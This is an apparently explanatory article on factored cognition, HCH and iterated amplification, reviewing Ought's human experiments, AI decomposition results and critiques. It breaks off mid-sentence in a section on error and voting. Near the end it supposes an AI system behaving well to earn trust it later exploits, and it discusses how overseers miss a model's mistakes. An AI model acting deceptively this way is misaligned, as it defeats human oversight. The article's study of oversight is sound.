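Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, acknowledged early on that its experiments were small and used people who knew the research background, and he thought larger ones would be necessary. Ought described its 2018 trials as a way to learn how to run such experiments, not as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. The film reviews came closer to a real test, but their arguments still had about four steps, while the two-layer tree in Ought's thought experiment has 10,101 people.

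The difference in size matters because a large tree can do things that a small one can't. In the activists example, a judge with many helpers could ask how old each activist is, have 25 people each read 200 characters of the review, and have someone else put the clues together. That might well fix the error. It's harder to see how it would help with the paragraph about small cruelties, where each reader would find nothing to report in their own piece. A large tree can also use extra nodes to check one another's work or just tidy notes, but with only seven turns there are none to spare for this.

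Slowness is also less of a problem for HCH than it was for Ought, since nobody has to run the tree that defines the right answer. A mistake counts against HCH if it would remain however long the tree ran. The one-line bug is a better example of this than any of the problems that players abandoned after an hour.

Some of the evidence still counts, however. Ought's staff and dozens of participants spent months looking for good ways to split questions about short reviews, and didn't find one that worked reliably. In HCH, a copy with 15 minutes has to find such a strategy or receive it in advance. More copies will help only if at least one of them can recognise a good strategy.

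Someone could also blame every failure on the tree being too small, and then no experiment would count against the hypothesis. A fair test would check whether accuracy keeps rising as arguments get deeper, while each judge sees the same amount of text. Ought hoped that a depth-5 argument would reliably settle more claims than a depth-2 one. If every claim has three subclaims, a depth-5 argument has 121 steps (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81). At the 7.5 judgments per step that Ought collected at depth 2, 49 such arguments would need about 44,000 judgments, nearly 30 times as many as it collected then. The weakest-link rule would probably have to change too, since a true claim would need to pass all 121 steps. Ought ended its experiments with people before trying anything of this size.

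## What have attempts to build the tree out of AI models shown?

Ought's trees stayed small because people are slow and expensive. Language models are cheap enough for researchers to run far larger trees, and one team has linked more than a million steps. A model also retains nothing from one call to the next unless someone passes it on, so researchers can easily give it only one piece of a task.

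Splitting a task might make the answers more accurate, and it might separately help a weaker judge tell good answers from bad ones. A model could solve a physics problem in a million small steps without helping the overseer tell whether the solution is right. Helping the judge matters more for HCH as a standard, but most experiments have measured accuracy, because that requires only an answer key.

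### Training a model to imitate an assisted human

Iterated amplification trains a model to approximate HCH. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version that answers questions. A human H receives a question Q, asks the current model X a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and then writes an answer to Q. H and X together are called Amplify(X). X is then trained to give the same answer as Amplify(X) when it receives Q alone. This makes X slightly better at answering subquestions, so H can answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

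At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help. H can still answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer harder questions by giving X the easy parts, X learns from those answers too, and the process repeats.

Suppose the training happened in separate rounds and X imitated perfectly. After one round, X would answer as H does alone. After two rounds, it would answer as H does with one layer of copies to consult, and each further round would add a layer. If training eventually stopped changing X, X would satisfy the equation that defines HCH, and in this sense HCH is the limit of iterated amplification.

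The splitting only produces training data, however, so the finished model doesn't contain a tree. Christiano and colleagues expect that X may learn to solve problems in a completely different way, including by treating them as a whole. They consider this flexibility important, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole. But an overseer can't check X's answer by reading the answers to its subquestions, because X may not have asked any.

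In practice, training introduces errors at several points. X never imitates the assisted human perfectly, so in the 2018 experiments it was always less accurate than the system it was learning from. To save human effort, the researchers also trained a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers, and these predictions can be wrong. X's training questions must also cover the subquestions that arise, or H will rely on X for questions X was not trained on. The process therefore approaches HCHᴾ, the version of HCH built on an imperfect predictor.

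*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a proposal that adds a safeguard against some of this. The assisted human provides answers for the model to imitate and also inspects the model as it changes during training.

### Five tasks with scripted decompositions

The 2018 experiments used five artificial tasks. In one of them, a permutation σ sends each of 64 items to one of the 64, and the model has to say where an item ends up after σ has acted on it k times. For k = 5, the question splits like this:

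σ⁵(x) = σ(σ²(σ²(x))).

The helper works out two applications, then two more from that result, and a lookup supplies the last one. The other tasks involved evaluating variables defined in terms of one another, summing a function over inputs that match a pattern, finding distances in a network, and finding the label of a group of connected points.

A program written for each task, rather than a person, played the role of H and split these questions. Whenever the program needed a basic fact, such as where σ sends one item, it immediately received the correct answer. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while iterated amplification called the scripted program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task.

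This shows that a model can learn to answer hard questions from a procedure for splitting them, without seeing the correct answers, and that its early mistakes don't necessarily ruin later training. But the splitting procedure was already a correct algorithm. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence on whether humans can split up interesting real tasks.

They argue that the requirement is modest. The helpers have to help, but they don't have to be efficient. If ten copies of X together do 10% better than one copy, X still has something to learn from. But the requirement has to hold again after every improvement. If X gets good enough that H can no longer get a better answer from several copies than from one, training stops there, however far X is from the judgment people wanted.

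The paper's example of a realistic task is comparing two designs for a public transit system. H might ask about usefulness, cost and risks, each of which leads to further questions, such as which routes a design serves badly. Combining the answers requires value judgments, for instance about which risks are acceptable. The hope is that X learns these judgments from H along with the facts. The experiments did not test this, because each of the five tasks had a single correct answer.

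### Summaries of whole novels

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) replaced the scripted program with human feedback and the puzzles with fiction. It used GPT-3 to summarise books that averaged more than 100,000 words, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time. A program cut each book into chunks. The model summarised each chunk, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. At each step, it could also read summaries of what came earlier in the book.

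People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two summaries. They judged each summary only against the text it condensed, which higher in the tree was a set of other summaries, so they could supervise summaries of books they had never read. Collecting the same kind of data from people who had read each book would have cost more than 50 times as much per item.

For each of 40 popular books from 2020, the researchers paid two people to read the book, write a summary and rate the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but on average they were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events.

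The ratings for whole books were also lower than those for any single step. People had approved each step by comparing it with the text it summarized, but that text already contained mistakes from lower in the tree. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, though the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. Somebody checking the summary against the passage alone could reasonably have approved it.

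Splitting the task made supervision possible where it would otherwise have been too expensive, but approval of the individual parts was not a reliable guide to the quality of the whole. The researchers knew this only because they could compare the results with the judgments of people who had read the books. Training on the whole tree, which might have corrected some of these errors, did no better than training on the first part.

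### Arithmetic, science questions and visible reasoning

EleutherAI, a research group that studies language models, tested whether breaking problems into pieces let GPT-3 solve ones it couldn't solve directly. The problems included nested arithmetic such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. GPT-3 either gave the answer at once or worked from the inside out, starting with 5 − 1 = 4 and then 4 × 8 = 32. Other problems used functions defined in terms of other functions, so answering one question required answering several more. For these, GPT-3 first listed the values it needed and then combined them.

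| Depth | Nested sums, step by step | Nested sums, direct | Branching functions, split | Branching functions, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Splitting helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell quickly with depth, partly because every step had to be right. At depth 3, nearly half of GPT-3's step-by-step answers to the nested sums were malformed, often because of unbalanced brackets. On word problems, where the model also had to work out which calculation to do, examples of worked solutions made almost no difference. Accuracy stayed between 20.8% and 22.5%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI suspected that the worked solutions didn't show how to get from the words to the calculation.

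Ought's 2022 software was for people who wanted to design the splits themselves. Ought used the word "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task. It also distinguished process-based systems, in which people supervise each step of the reasoning, from outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the result. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes how a developer could build a process-based system that answers questions about scientific papers. The developer starts with a trivial recipe, compares its answers with known good ones, uses a tool called ICE to find the step that failed, and splits or changes that step.

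The recipes mostly improved accuracy by helping the model make better use of long texts. They also made its mistakes easier to trace, which is useful for judging. But the developer detected mistakes by comparing the answer with a known good one, which an overseer judging the particle accelerator doesn't have.

A record of reasoning is only worth checking if the model relied on it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested this by putting misleading cues in the prompt and checking whether they affected the answer. Reasoning was more faithful when the model answered its subquestions separately than when it wrote out its reasoning in one go, which is a reason to split questions apart from any effect on accuracy. However, the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question and could still reach the right answer,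 in which case the subquestions don't fully explain how it got there.

### A million steps without an error

By 2025, models were reliable enough for much longer chains. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier test, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

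Meyerson and colleagues had each model call work out only one move. The call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. At least three calls worked on every move, and the system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. It threw out responses longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to come from faulty reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

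The voting was essential because, with about one wrong answer in a thousand, a chain without it would go wrong roughly a thousand times. Voting only helps if different calls make different mistakes. In a trial on 10,000 sampled steps, two separate runs never got the same step wrong. In the full puzzle, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding badly formatted responses reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

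Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a survey of how models divide up problems, that voting relies on the assumption that the most frequent answer is correct. This is fairly safe for moving a disk, but less so for questions like whether a risk is acceptable, where the calls come from the same model and may all share a bias.

The researchers wrote the strategy into every prompt to test whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could find one. Each call applied a rule that somebody else supplied, like the copies of Hugh who act out a Turing machine. The result is strong evidence that models can do very small tasks reliably enough to chain a million of them together, but it provides little evidence about whether a tree could discover what those tasks should be. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can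 split this way, or for which finding the split would take too much computation. They also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where models proposed the splits and voted on them.

Isolating each step also has a drawback. *LEAD* (2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi and a second puzzle to compare fully isolated steps with a method in which the model does as many steps as it can before starting again from the current position. Isolated steps avoid the confusion that builds up over a long history. But a position alone doesn't show whether an earlier mistake led to it, so a call that receives only the position will carry on from there.

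### Models that call themselves

In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model decides how to split the task, whereas people decided this in the million-step experiment. The system stores a long text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model little more than the text's length and opening. The model writes code to search the text, cut it up and call a model on the pieces. The variable works much like one of Ought's pointers, since the model can pass on text it hasn't read. At recursion depth 0, the model can write code but can't call another model. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths the models it calls can make calls of their own.

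The researchers tested GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling its calls, and Qwen3-Coder, an open model, on four tasks. The first was answering questions about a body of code, and the second was answering questions by combining information from several of 1,000 documents. The third, the list task, required labelling almost every entry in a long list and adding up the labels. The fourth, the pairs task, required comparing almost every pair of entries.

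| System | Code | Documents | List | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
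| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Much of the improvement came from searching the documents with code, not from splitting up the thinking. The documents were too long for GPT-5 to read at once, so it scored zero alone, but with code it reached 88% at depth 0. Further calls added only four points. They helped much more on the list and the pairs, where the model had to interpret almost every entry and a keyword search wasn't enough. GPT-5's score on the pairs rose with each increase in depth, though the task had only 20 questions.

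Qwen3-Coder usually got worse with more depth. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to errors in the code it wrote, which did more damage when the models it called made the same kind of error. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found that they overthought and made redundant calls, which led to badly formatted answers, long delays and very high token use. More layers therefore help only when the nodes are already competent, as Christiano suspected when he wrote about consulting one's own considered judgment.

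Another test used problems with several interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% as a recursive model at depth 1. When the researchers added hints about how to split the problems, it solved 65.6%. The hints helped most in mathematics and computer science.

| Area | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive | Recursive, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
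| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

In mathematics, the model did much worse when it could split the problem up, until someone told it how to do so. Yang and colleagues describe the same weakness more generally, noting that a model that chooses its own subtasks may skip necessary ones or add irrelevant ones. Ought's participants also had trouble finding good ways to split questions.

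### When a model can do the whole task

Models trained end to end on whole tasks, rather than on predefined subtasks, can now do some tasks that would take a person many hours. They work step by step, which Yang and colleagues count as implicit decomposition. But a single model chooses each step and can see much of its earlier work, so the process is closer to one person thinking for a long time than to a tree of copies who each see one question.

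This weakens the case for factored cognition as a source of capability, because developers have little reason to split up a task that a model can do whole. The million-step result also looks so impressive because it is compared with models from 2025 that had to write out every move in one go.

An overseer may still need to split up evaluation, because a model that works alone for many hours produces more than the overseer can easily check. Meyerson and colleagues also argue that splitting work into steps helps with safety, since people can audit and restrict a step more easily if it has a narrow purpose. Splitting up evaluation helps only if people who look at the parts catch mistakes they would otherwise miss.

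### People judging the pieces

Two studies from 2026 come closest to testing this. In both, people answered questions with help from a model that had split the questions into subtasks. The researchers hoped for complementarity, meaning that people and models would make different mistakes and do better together than either could alone.

The earlier one, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), came out in May. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer. People answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, and GPT-5-mini then combined the subtask answers into a final answer. The researchers tried this on 191 questions, chosen because the model was unusually unsure of them.

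Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages of text, by 18 points on very difficult academic questions, and by 10 points on factual questions that people could look up. It fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but at most about 15 of the 191 questions came from that set.

The largest gain, on the long passages, is weak evidence about human judgment because people handled only 0.5% of the subtasks and GPT-5-mini handled nearly all the others. The factual questions are a better test, since people handled almost half of those subtasks.

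Splitting made no difference on any of the three deception datasets, where people had to judge whether someone or something was being dishonest. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini split up the content of a conversation instead of the question about it. If an AI system was giving gardening advice, the subtasks were about gardening, and people could have answered them all correctly without considering the overseer's question of whether the system was behaving suspiciously.

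Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested a revised version in a much larger study from October. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about things an overseer might need to check, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. This time the model, Gemini, stated the overall goal and explained why each subtask mattered. That should make it harder to lose sight of the question, but it also meant the subtasks were no longer self-contained. Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about, and people could edit them.

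The most common answer in groups of three people was right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% of the time with the subtasks. With the subtasks, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions that Gemini got right when working alone, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong.

Gemini was right on about 63% of the questions, so the gain on those questions added about 7.3 points to people's overall accuracy, and the loss on the rest subtracted about 5.3. Someone who copied Gemini every time would also have done slightly better than the unaided groups, without catching any of its mistakes. People with subtasks seem to have moved somewhat towards copying Gemini. Their accuracy on detailed plans that were unsafe fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

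Shi and colleagues compared conditions in a way that can't establish whether the subtasks caused these changes. In their version of delegation, Xu and colleagues also found no such difference between questions the model got right and those it got wrong, though they had far fewer questions. One likely reason for the October result is that people mostly reviewed answers instead of producing them. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank.

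In HCH, a copy of the overseer decides what to ask about the accelerator, and other copies answer. In both of these studies, the model whose mistakes people needed to catch also split the question and supplied most of the answers. A closer test would have people, or weaker models working for them, choose the subquestions and answer them before seeing the stronger model's answer. It would then measure their accuracy on the questions the stronger model got wrong.

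## What knowledge and insight is lost when thinking is split up?

Even if people chose and answered every subquestion in a tree themselves, they could together end up knowing less than one person who spent the same total number of hours on the problem. Someone who studies physics for years acquires skills, has hunches that turn out to be right, and notices when a new fact clashes with an old one. Critics of HCH doubt that these abilities survive when the hours are split among thousands of people. Some also argue that so many people couldn't organise themselves.

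### A billion days and no fluent student

Christiano guessed in a comment that a tree of about 1.1 billion people, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions, could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity. The exchange ends with a reader, who thought a day was too short even for calculus, asking what a typical day would look like for people at different levels.

The easiest days to imagine are those of the people at the bottom, the billion (90% of the total) who have nobody to consult. Someone who has never seen calculus can still differentiate x² sin x to get 2x sin x + x² cos x if the question comes with the product rule and a short table of derivatives. Checking that a proposed spacetime satisfies Einstein's equations takes a great many steps, but most of them are about this hard.

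Waiting for answers doesn't use up any of the first person's day, so they can ask their questions one at a time and include what they have learned in each new one. By the time they ask the tenth, nine subtrees have done 999,999,999 days of work. Knowledge can therefore build up in the tree, but whoever receives it has one day to take it in. At five minutes a page, a person can read 96 pages of mathematics in an eight-hour day, with no time left to use them. Pointers let this person look up more, but someone who first saw calculus that morning has little basis for deciding what to look up.

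Notes can replace some of a fluent person's knowledge, as the table of derivatives does. They are worse at replacing a sense of what to try next, such as the hunch that the geometry of curved surfaces might describe gravity. Christiano's guess is easier to believe if the copies have a library, because learning general relativity from a textbook is much easier than discovering it. He didn't say whether he assumed they had one.

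### Ramanujan and the house numbers

In a podcast interview, Rohin Shah cited geniuses like the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as the hard cases for factored cognition. Ramanujan could hear a difficult problem and immediately get the answer, but when people asked how, he could say little more than that he had asked himself what the answer should be. Thinking that relies on "magic flashes of intuition" doesn't seem to split into ten-minute questions.

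Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* discusses a story about Ramanujan and a puzzle. A street has between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1, and the house numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan said he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on).

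A commenter on Zhu's post thought this was less mysterious than it sounds. If the house is number x on a street of n houses, the two totals are equal when

x² = n(n + 1)/2.

Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 gives

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1,

which is a case of Pell's equation, a famous equation that mathematicians solve with continued fractions. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288. The commenter thought that an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation within a minute and would then think of continued fractions at once.

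The commenter also cited the mathematician Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. Ramanujan once told a visitor that 1729, the visitor's taxi number, was the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). He had written this down before he came to Cambridge.

According to the commenter, people who spend hundreds or thousands of hours on one area of mathematics start to see such connections quickly. This makes Ramanujan's insight less mysterious, but it doesn't help the tree much, because no copy in the tree has hundreds of hours.

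Rafael Harth, who thinks that individuals also reason by asking themselves subquestions, argues in *Intuition* that there is no separate intuitive way of thinking, and that people say "intuition" when they can't explain a result afterwards. The answer to 8 × 5 comes to mind immediately, but nobody credits intuition for it, because anyone can justify it by adding. A mathematician who feels that a conjecture is true may call this intuition until they find a proof, and then point to the proof even though the feeling came first.

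On this view, Ramanujan's thinking was like everyone else's, except that he could do more in a single step. Harth doesn't find this reassuring, because if there is only one way of thinking, then most of it is hidden, as Ramanujan's was. People see the result of a step but not how their brain produced it. Harth calls these steps "primitives", a term borrowed from another researcher. For example, a computer scientist may know 2¹⁰ immediately while someone else has to keep doubling, and a chess professional sees at once that a position is promising.

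Subquestions can connect primitives but can't split one up, so the comparison with individual thinking doesn't cover the step that one person must do alone. At every node, Hugh has to read the replies himself and decide what they imply together.

New primitives usually come from experience and talent. Harth doubts that mastering a field literally takes the popular figure of 10,000 hours, but anything close to that is far too long for one copy. He concludes that the tree can start with an expert's primitives if Hugh is an expert, but can't add many more. For the accelerator, that means choosing between copying a physicist and copying the overseer. One participant in a later debate about HCH suggested using a team instead of one human, or different humans at different levels. The overseer could then be at the top with physicists below, but the physicists would be outside advisers who help set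 the standard, and the original tree has no such advisers.

Using many copies can make up for some missing insight. Even if none of the copies in a tree has heard of Pell's equation, they can try every street length from 50 to 500 and will find 288. Searching for an idea is harder. If Hugh's answers depend only on what he reads, a million copies given the same question will give the same reply, so somebody has to vary the question, perhaps by asking each copy to try a different area of mathematics. When one of them replies "continued fractions", a copy who doesn't know what those are has to recognize that the suggestion is worth pursuing.

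Zhu's own concern was whether HCH is ascription universal, which would require it to be better informed than an AI theorem-prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. Wei Dai guessed that the tree would have to reverse-engineer the prover, learning why its methods work and then reproducing them. He thought the tree could plausibly do this, but doubted that it could do so quickly. Christiano had assumed that a tree with a budget of kN, for some small k, could oversee any computation that a tree with a budget of N could simulate. If reverse-engineering the prover takes N² steps instead, overseeing a computation of a million steps would take a trillion. The extra computation is a problem for a system trained to approximate the tree, even if it doesn't matter for HCH as a definition.

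### The meeting that nobody can interrupt

Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI alignment and the brain, describes a person's understanding as many small routines running in parallel, each idle until a particular cue triggers it. For example, programmers can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same way on Windows and Mac, despite its exceptions, because seeing a file path or a call to a system library reminds them of the relevant exception.

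Byrnes compares this to a team meeting, where someone sits quietly until a colleague suggests an idea they tried last week without success, and then interrupts. In factored cognition, by contrast, a person presents a report and leaves, so if something they know becomes relevant an hour later, nobody hears about it. This is why he is cautiously pessimistic. Harth, whom he was addressing, had reached similar conclusions but thought the problem might still have a solution.

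In HCH, however, everyone at the meeting is Hugh, so if Hugh knew about file paths before the tree started, every copy knows about them too. The tree can lose knowledge that a copy picks up during its own few minutes of work. It can also fail to use knowledge that every copy has, because nothing in the question brings it to mind. A copy who checks whether a function adds up a list correctly won't think about file paths if the question doesn't mention where the code will run. Some judges in Ought's film-review experiment had a related problem, because the context they needed was elsewhere in the review.

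In strong HCH, a node that has a pointer to the copy who ran an earlier test can send a follow-up message asking whether a new idea has already failed. But the node has to think of asking, whereas a colleague in a meeting would bring up the failure unprompted. Pointers to data have the same limit, because a node can't tell from a label that the material behind it has just become important.

The tree could try to find conflicts by comparing every combination of findings. With 1,000 findings, there are 499,500 pairs to check. Some conflicts only appear when three findings are compared together, and there are about 166 million sets of three. A hypothetical tree can be large enough to check them all, so the number of comparisons matters less than whether each finding is short enough to be compared with others out of context.

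Written notes are a solution that takes less work. The notes that workers leave for each other in Ought's scheme could include warnings such as "If anyone moves the accelerator to another site, redo the vibration calculation." Marking pages as stale when an answer changes has a similar effect. But both methods require somebody to have seen the connection in advance, and the most useful interruptions in a meeting are often about connections that nobody had seen.

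A defender of factored cognition once asked critics what a person can do with knowledge in their own head that a group can't do when that knowledge is split among its members. The best answer seems to be noticing an unexpected connection.

### Would copies make better colleagues?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that ordinary companies provide plenty of evidence that people can't split up problems well. In a deliberately one-sided post, he renames HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". In his view, organisations lack coordination and good interfaces between the people who do different parts of the work. Defenders of HCH might say that real bureaucracies suffer from office politics, while copies of Hugh would all be trying to help. Wentworth replies that most bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help too.

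One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner has only a rough idea of what they want and needs help from a lawyer, who knows the law but not what the owner wants. Wentworth expects that an owner with legal expertise would usually produce a much better contract than the two of them together. He has seen the same thing with product designers and engineers, and with mortgage salespeople and their customers. Firms have strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but he thinks they still have no good general solution.

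A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams had a similar view. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but they have to keep explaining things to each other until their understanding of the task largely overlaps. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, and a person who knows only about the laser won't think of it. The commenter expected such a project to collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

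Copies of Hugh would at least start with the same knowledge and values, unlike a lawyer and a client. Wei Dai thought this difference might be crucial. Economists' models of why firms and markets are inefficient assume that people have different interests, and he argued that most of the inefficiency in these models would disappear without that assumption. Real organisations also have to limit how many coordinators they employ, while an imaginary tree can include any number. Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but he didn't think Wentworth had explained why shared goals and unlimited labour wouldn't be enough.

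Wentworth answered from his experience of start-ups with about 20 people, where staff mostly shared a goal but still had plenty of coordination problems. He thinks much of the difficulty is working out which contributions led to which results, and good intentions don't provide that information.

Another commenter described a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other to be honest, but spent hours each week negotiating over what each of them could do. Eventually they replaced the rules with a price. Each person did what they liked and paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on, so an outing with a one-in-10,000 chance cost $100. From the price, each person could see how much their risks mattered to everyone else, which nobody could easily have worked out alone. Copies of Hugh know each other's values, so they have less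 to find out. But they still don't know how hard each other's tasks are, which a node needs to know to divide up its budget.

Shah added that a tree of AI models can set up an elaborate system of rules once and use it at every node, while a human organisation has to teach its rules to every employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if the case for HCH depends on such rules, testing them on people should be a high priority. He was less impressed by Shah's argument that an enormous tree would have strategies that no human organisation has, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and someone could defend any bad idea by claiming it might work at a much larger scale.

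Ought's relay experiment, which Wentworth cites, doesn't settle how much is lost when thinking is split up. Even Shah, who is more hopeful about HCH than Wentworth, predicted poor results before anyone played. He expected one hard problem to take the relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone, which meant over 1,500 players with ten minutes each. He later said he would have been much more optimistic if each player had 30 minutes.

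Shah and Wentworth disagree partly because they imagine their own copies working together differently. Shah imagines that a coalition of his copies would do far better than one copy, once they had time to develop a way of working together. Wentworth imagines his copies politely refusing to join a bureaucracy and instead forming small teams, with online forums and bounties for solving problems. He suspects that most people believe an organisation of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are wrong.

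Nobody can test this with people. The closest test uses trees of identical AI models, which worked extremely well when a human supplied the plan but much less reliably when the model had to make its own. This result fits Wentworth's concern about how to divide the work better than it fits the idea that bureaucracies fail because their members want different things.

### How people choose where to split

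Psychologists have studied how people break up tasks when they work alone. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals that make planning easier without making the result much worse. For example, someone who wants to get from work to the post office might head for a familiar café first, because the rest of the route is easier to plan from there. The value of aiming for a subgoal z from a starting point s is

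R(s, z) = −E[length of route + planning time],

where E stands for the average over the plans the person might come up with. The best subgoals are the ones that give the highest total value, averaged over all the journeys the person might need to make.

A badly chosen subgoal can be worse than none. A person who wanders at random around a ring of eight locations, stepping left or right with equal probability, takes 16 steps on average to reach the opposite location. If they must first visit the location halfway along one side, each half takes 12 steps on average, for a total of 24. As Correa and colleagues note, a subgoal never shortens a random walk. In their own example, aiming for the midpoint reduced the work for two systematic search methods. Whether a split is good therefore depends on how the parts will be done, which may partly explain why GPT-5.2 got worse at mathematics when it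 could divide up the problems itself.

The researchers then tested 806 people, who each learned a map of eight locations by making 60 short journeys and then said which locations they would use as subgoals. Their choices fitted the planning-cost theory better than two rival accounts of what subgoals are for. A simpler rule, betweenness centrality, matched their choices best. It favours locations that lie on many of the shortest routes. People who used subgoals less often also tended to take longer routes, although the correlation was weak (0.29).

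These participants knew the whole map before they chose, whereas a node has to split a question it has only just read. It can send out copies to explore first, but it has to work from their reports. Applying betweenness centrality exactly would mean finding the shortest routes between every pair of locations, and Correa and colleagues think people probably use an approximation that takes less computation. Finding such an approximation for a question about physics is presumably much harder than for a map of eight locations. The participants also planned both halves of each journey themselves, so their success doesn't show that a stranger could have taken over halfway.

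### If the tree only has to judge

Most of these losses matter less if an AI system supplies both the accelerator design and an explanation of it. A person can check that 204² and 288 × 289 ÷ 2 are both 41,616 without having Ramanujan's insight. Zhu doubted that explicit verbal steps could reproduce the intuitions behind Ramanujan's results, but he thought such steps were enough to verify the results. Mathematicians have verified most of Ramanujan's claims.

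The copies' short lives are still a handicap. A copy can check one line of a proof with the help of a page of definitions, but deciding whether an approximation is safe for an unusual magnet may take someone who has seen it fail. In reply to Wei Dai, a commenter suggested a cautious policy of treating any computation that the tree can't understand within its budget as a problem. This would again reject good designs because they are hard to follow. Alternatively, the tree could trust the system's hunches if its earlier ones were right. That is reasonable as long as the system isn't behaving well just to earn trust that it will later exploit.

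The work is also easier to organise, because the explanation already comes in parts. But the system under review chose where to split the question, and that split may hide a problem that falls between two parts.

The inability to interrupt is more serious for a judge. Some copy will read any false step in the explanation, but no copy will come across something the explanation leaves out. A person who had spent a year on the design might notice the omission because of something they read months earlier. An experienced engineer may also feel uneasy about a design before they can say why, and that unease is evidence. A tree of copies of the same engineer would have that evidence only if one copy saw enough of the design to become uneasy and the copies above it took a warning without reasons seriously.

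## Can every step look right while the tree's conclusion is wrong?

A tree's conclusion can be wrong even if the tree has all the knowledge it needs and every copy of Hugh in it is careful and means well. The error may be one that none of the copies can notice.

### Small mistakes and shared mistakes

The simplest cause is ordinary error. If an answer depends on 1,000 steps and a copy gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,101 steps, one for each person in Ought's two-layer tree, the chance is about 1 in 25,000.

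Voting fixes this if the mistakes are independent. Suppose three copies do each step and the majority answer stands. A step now goes wrong only if at least two of the three make a mistake, which has a probability of

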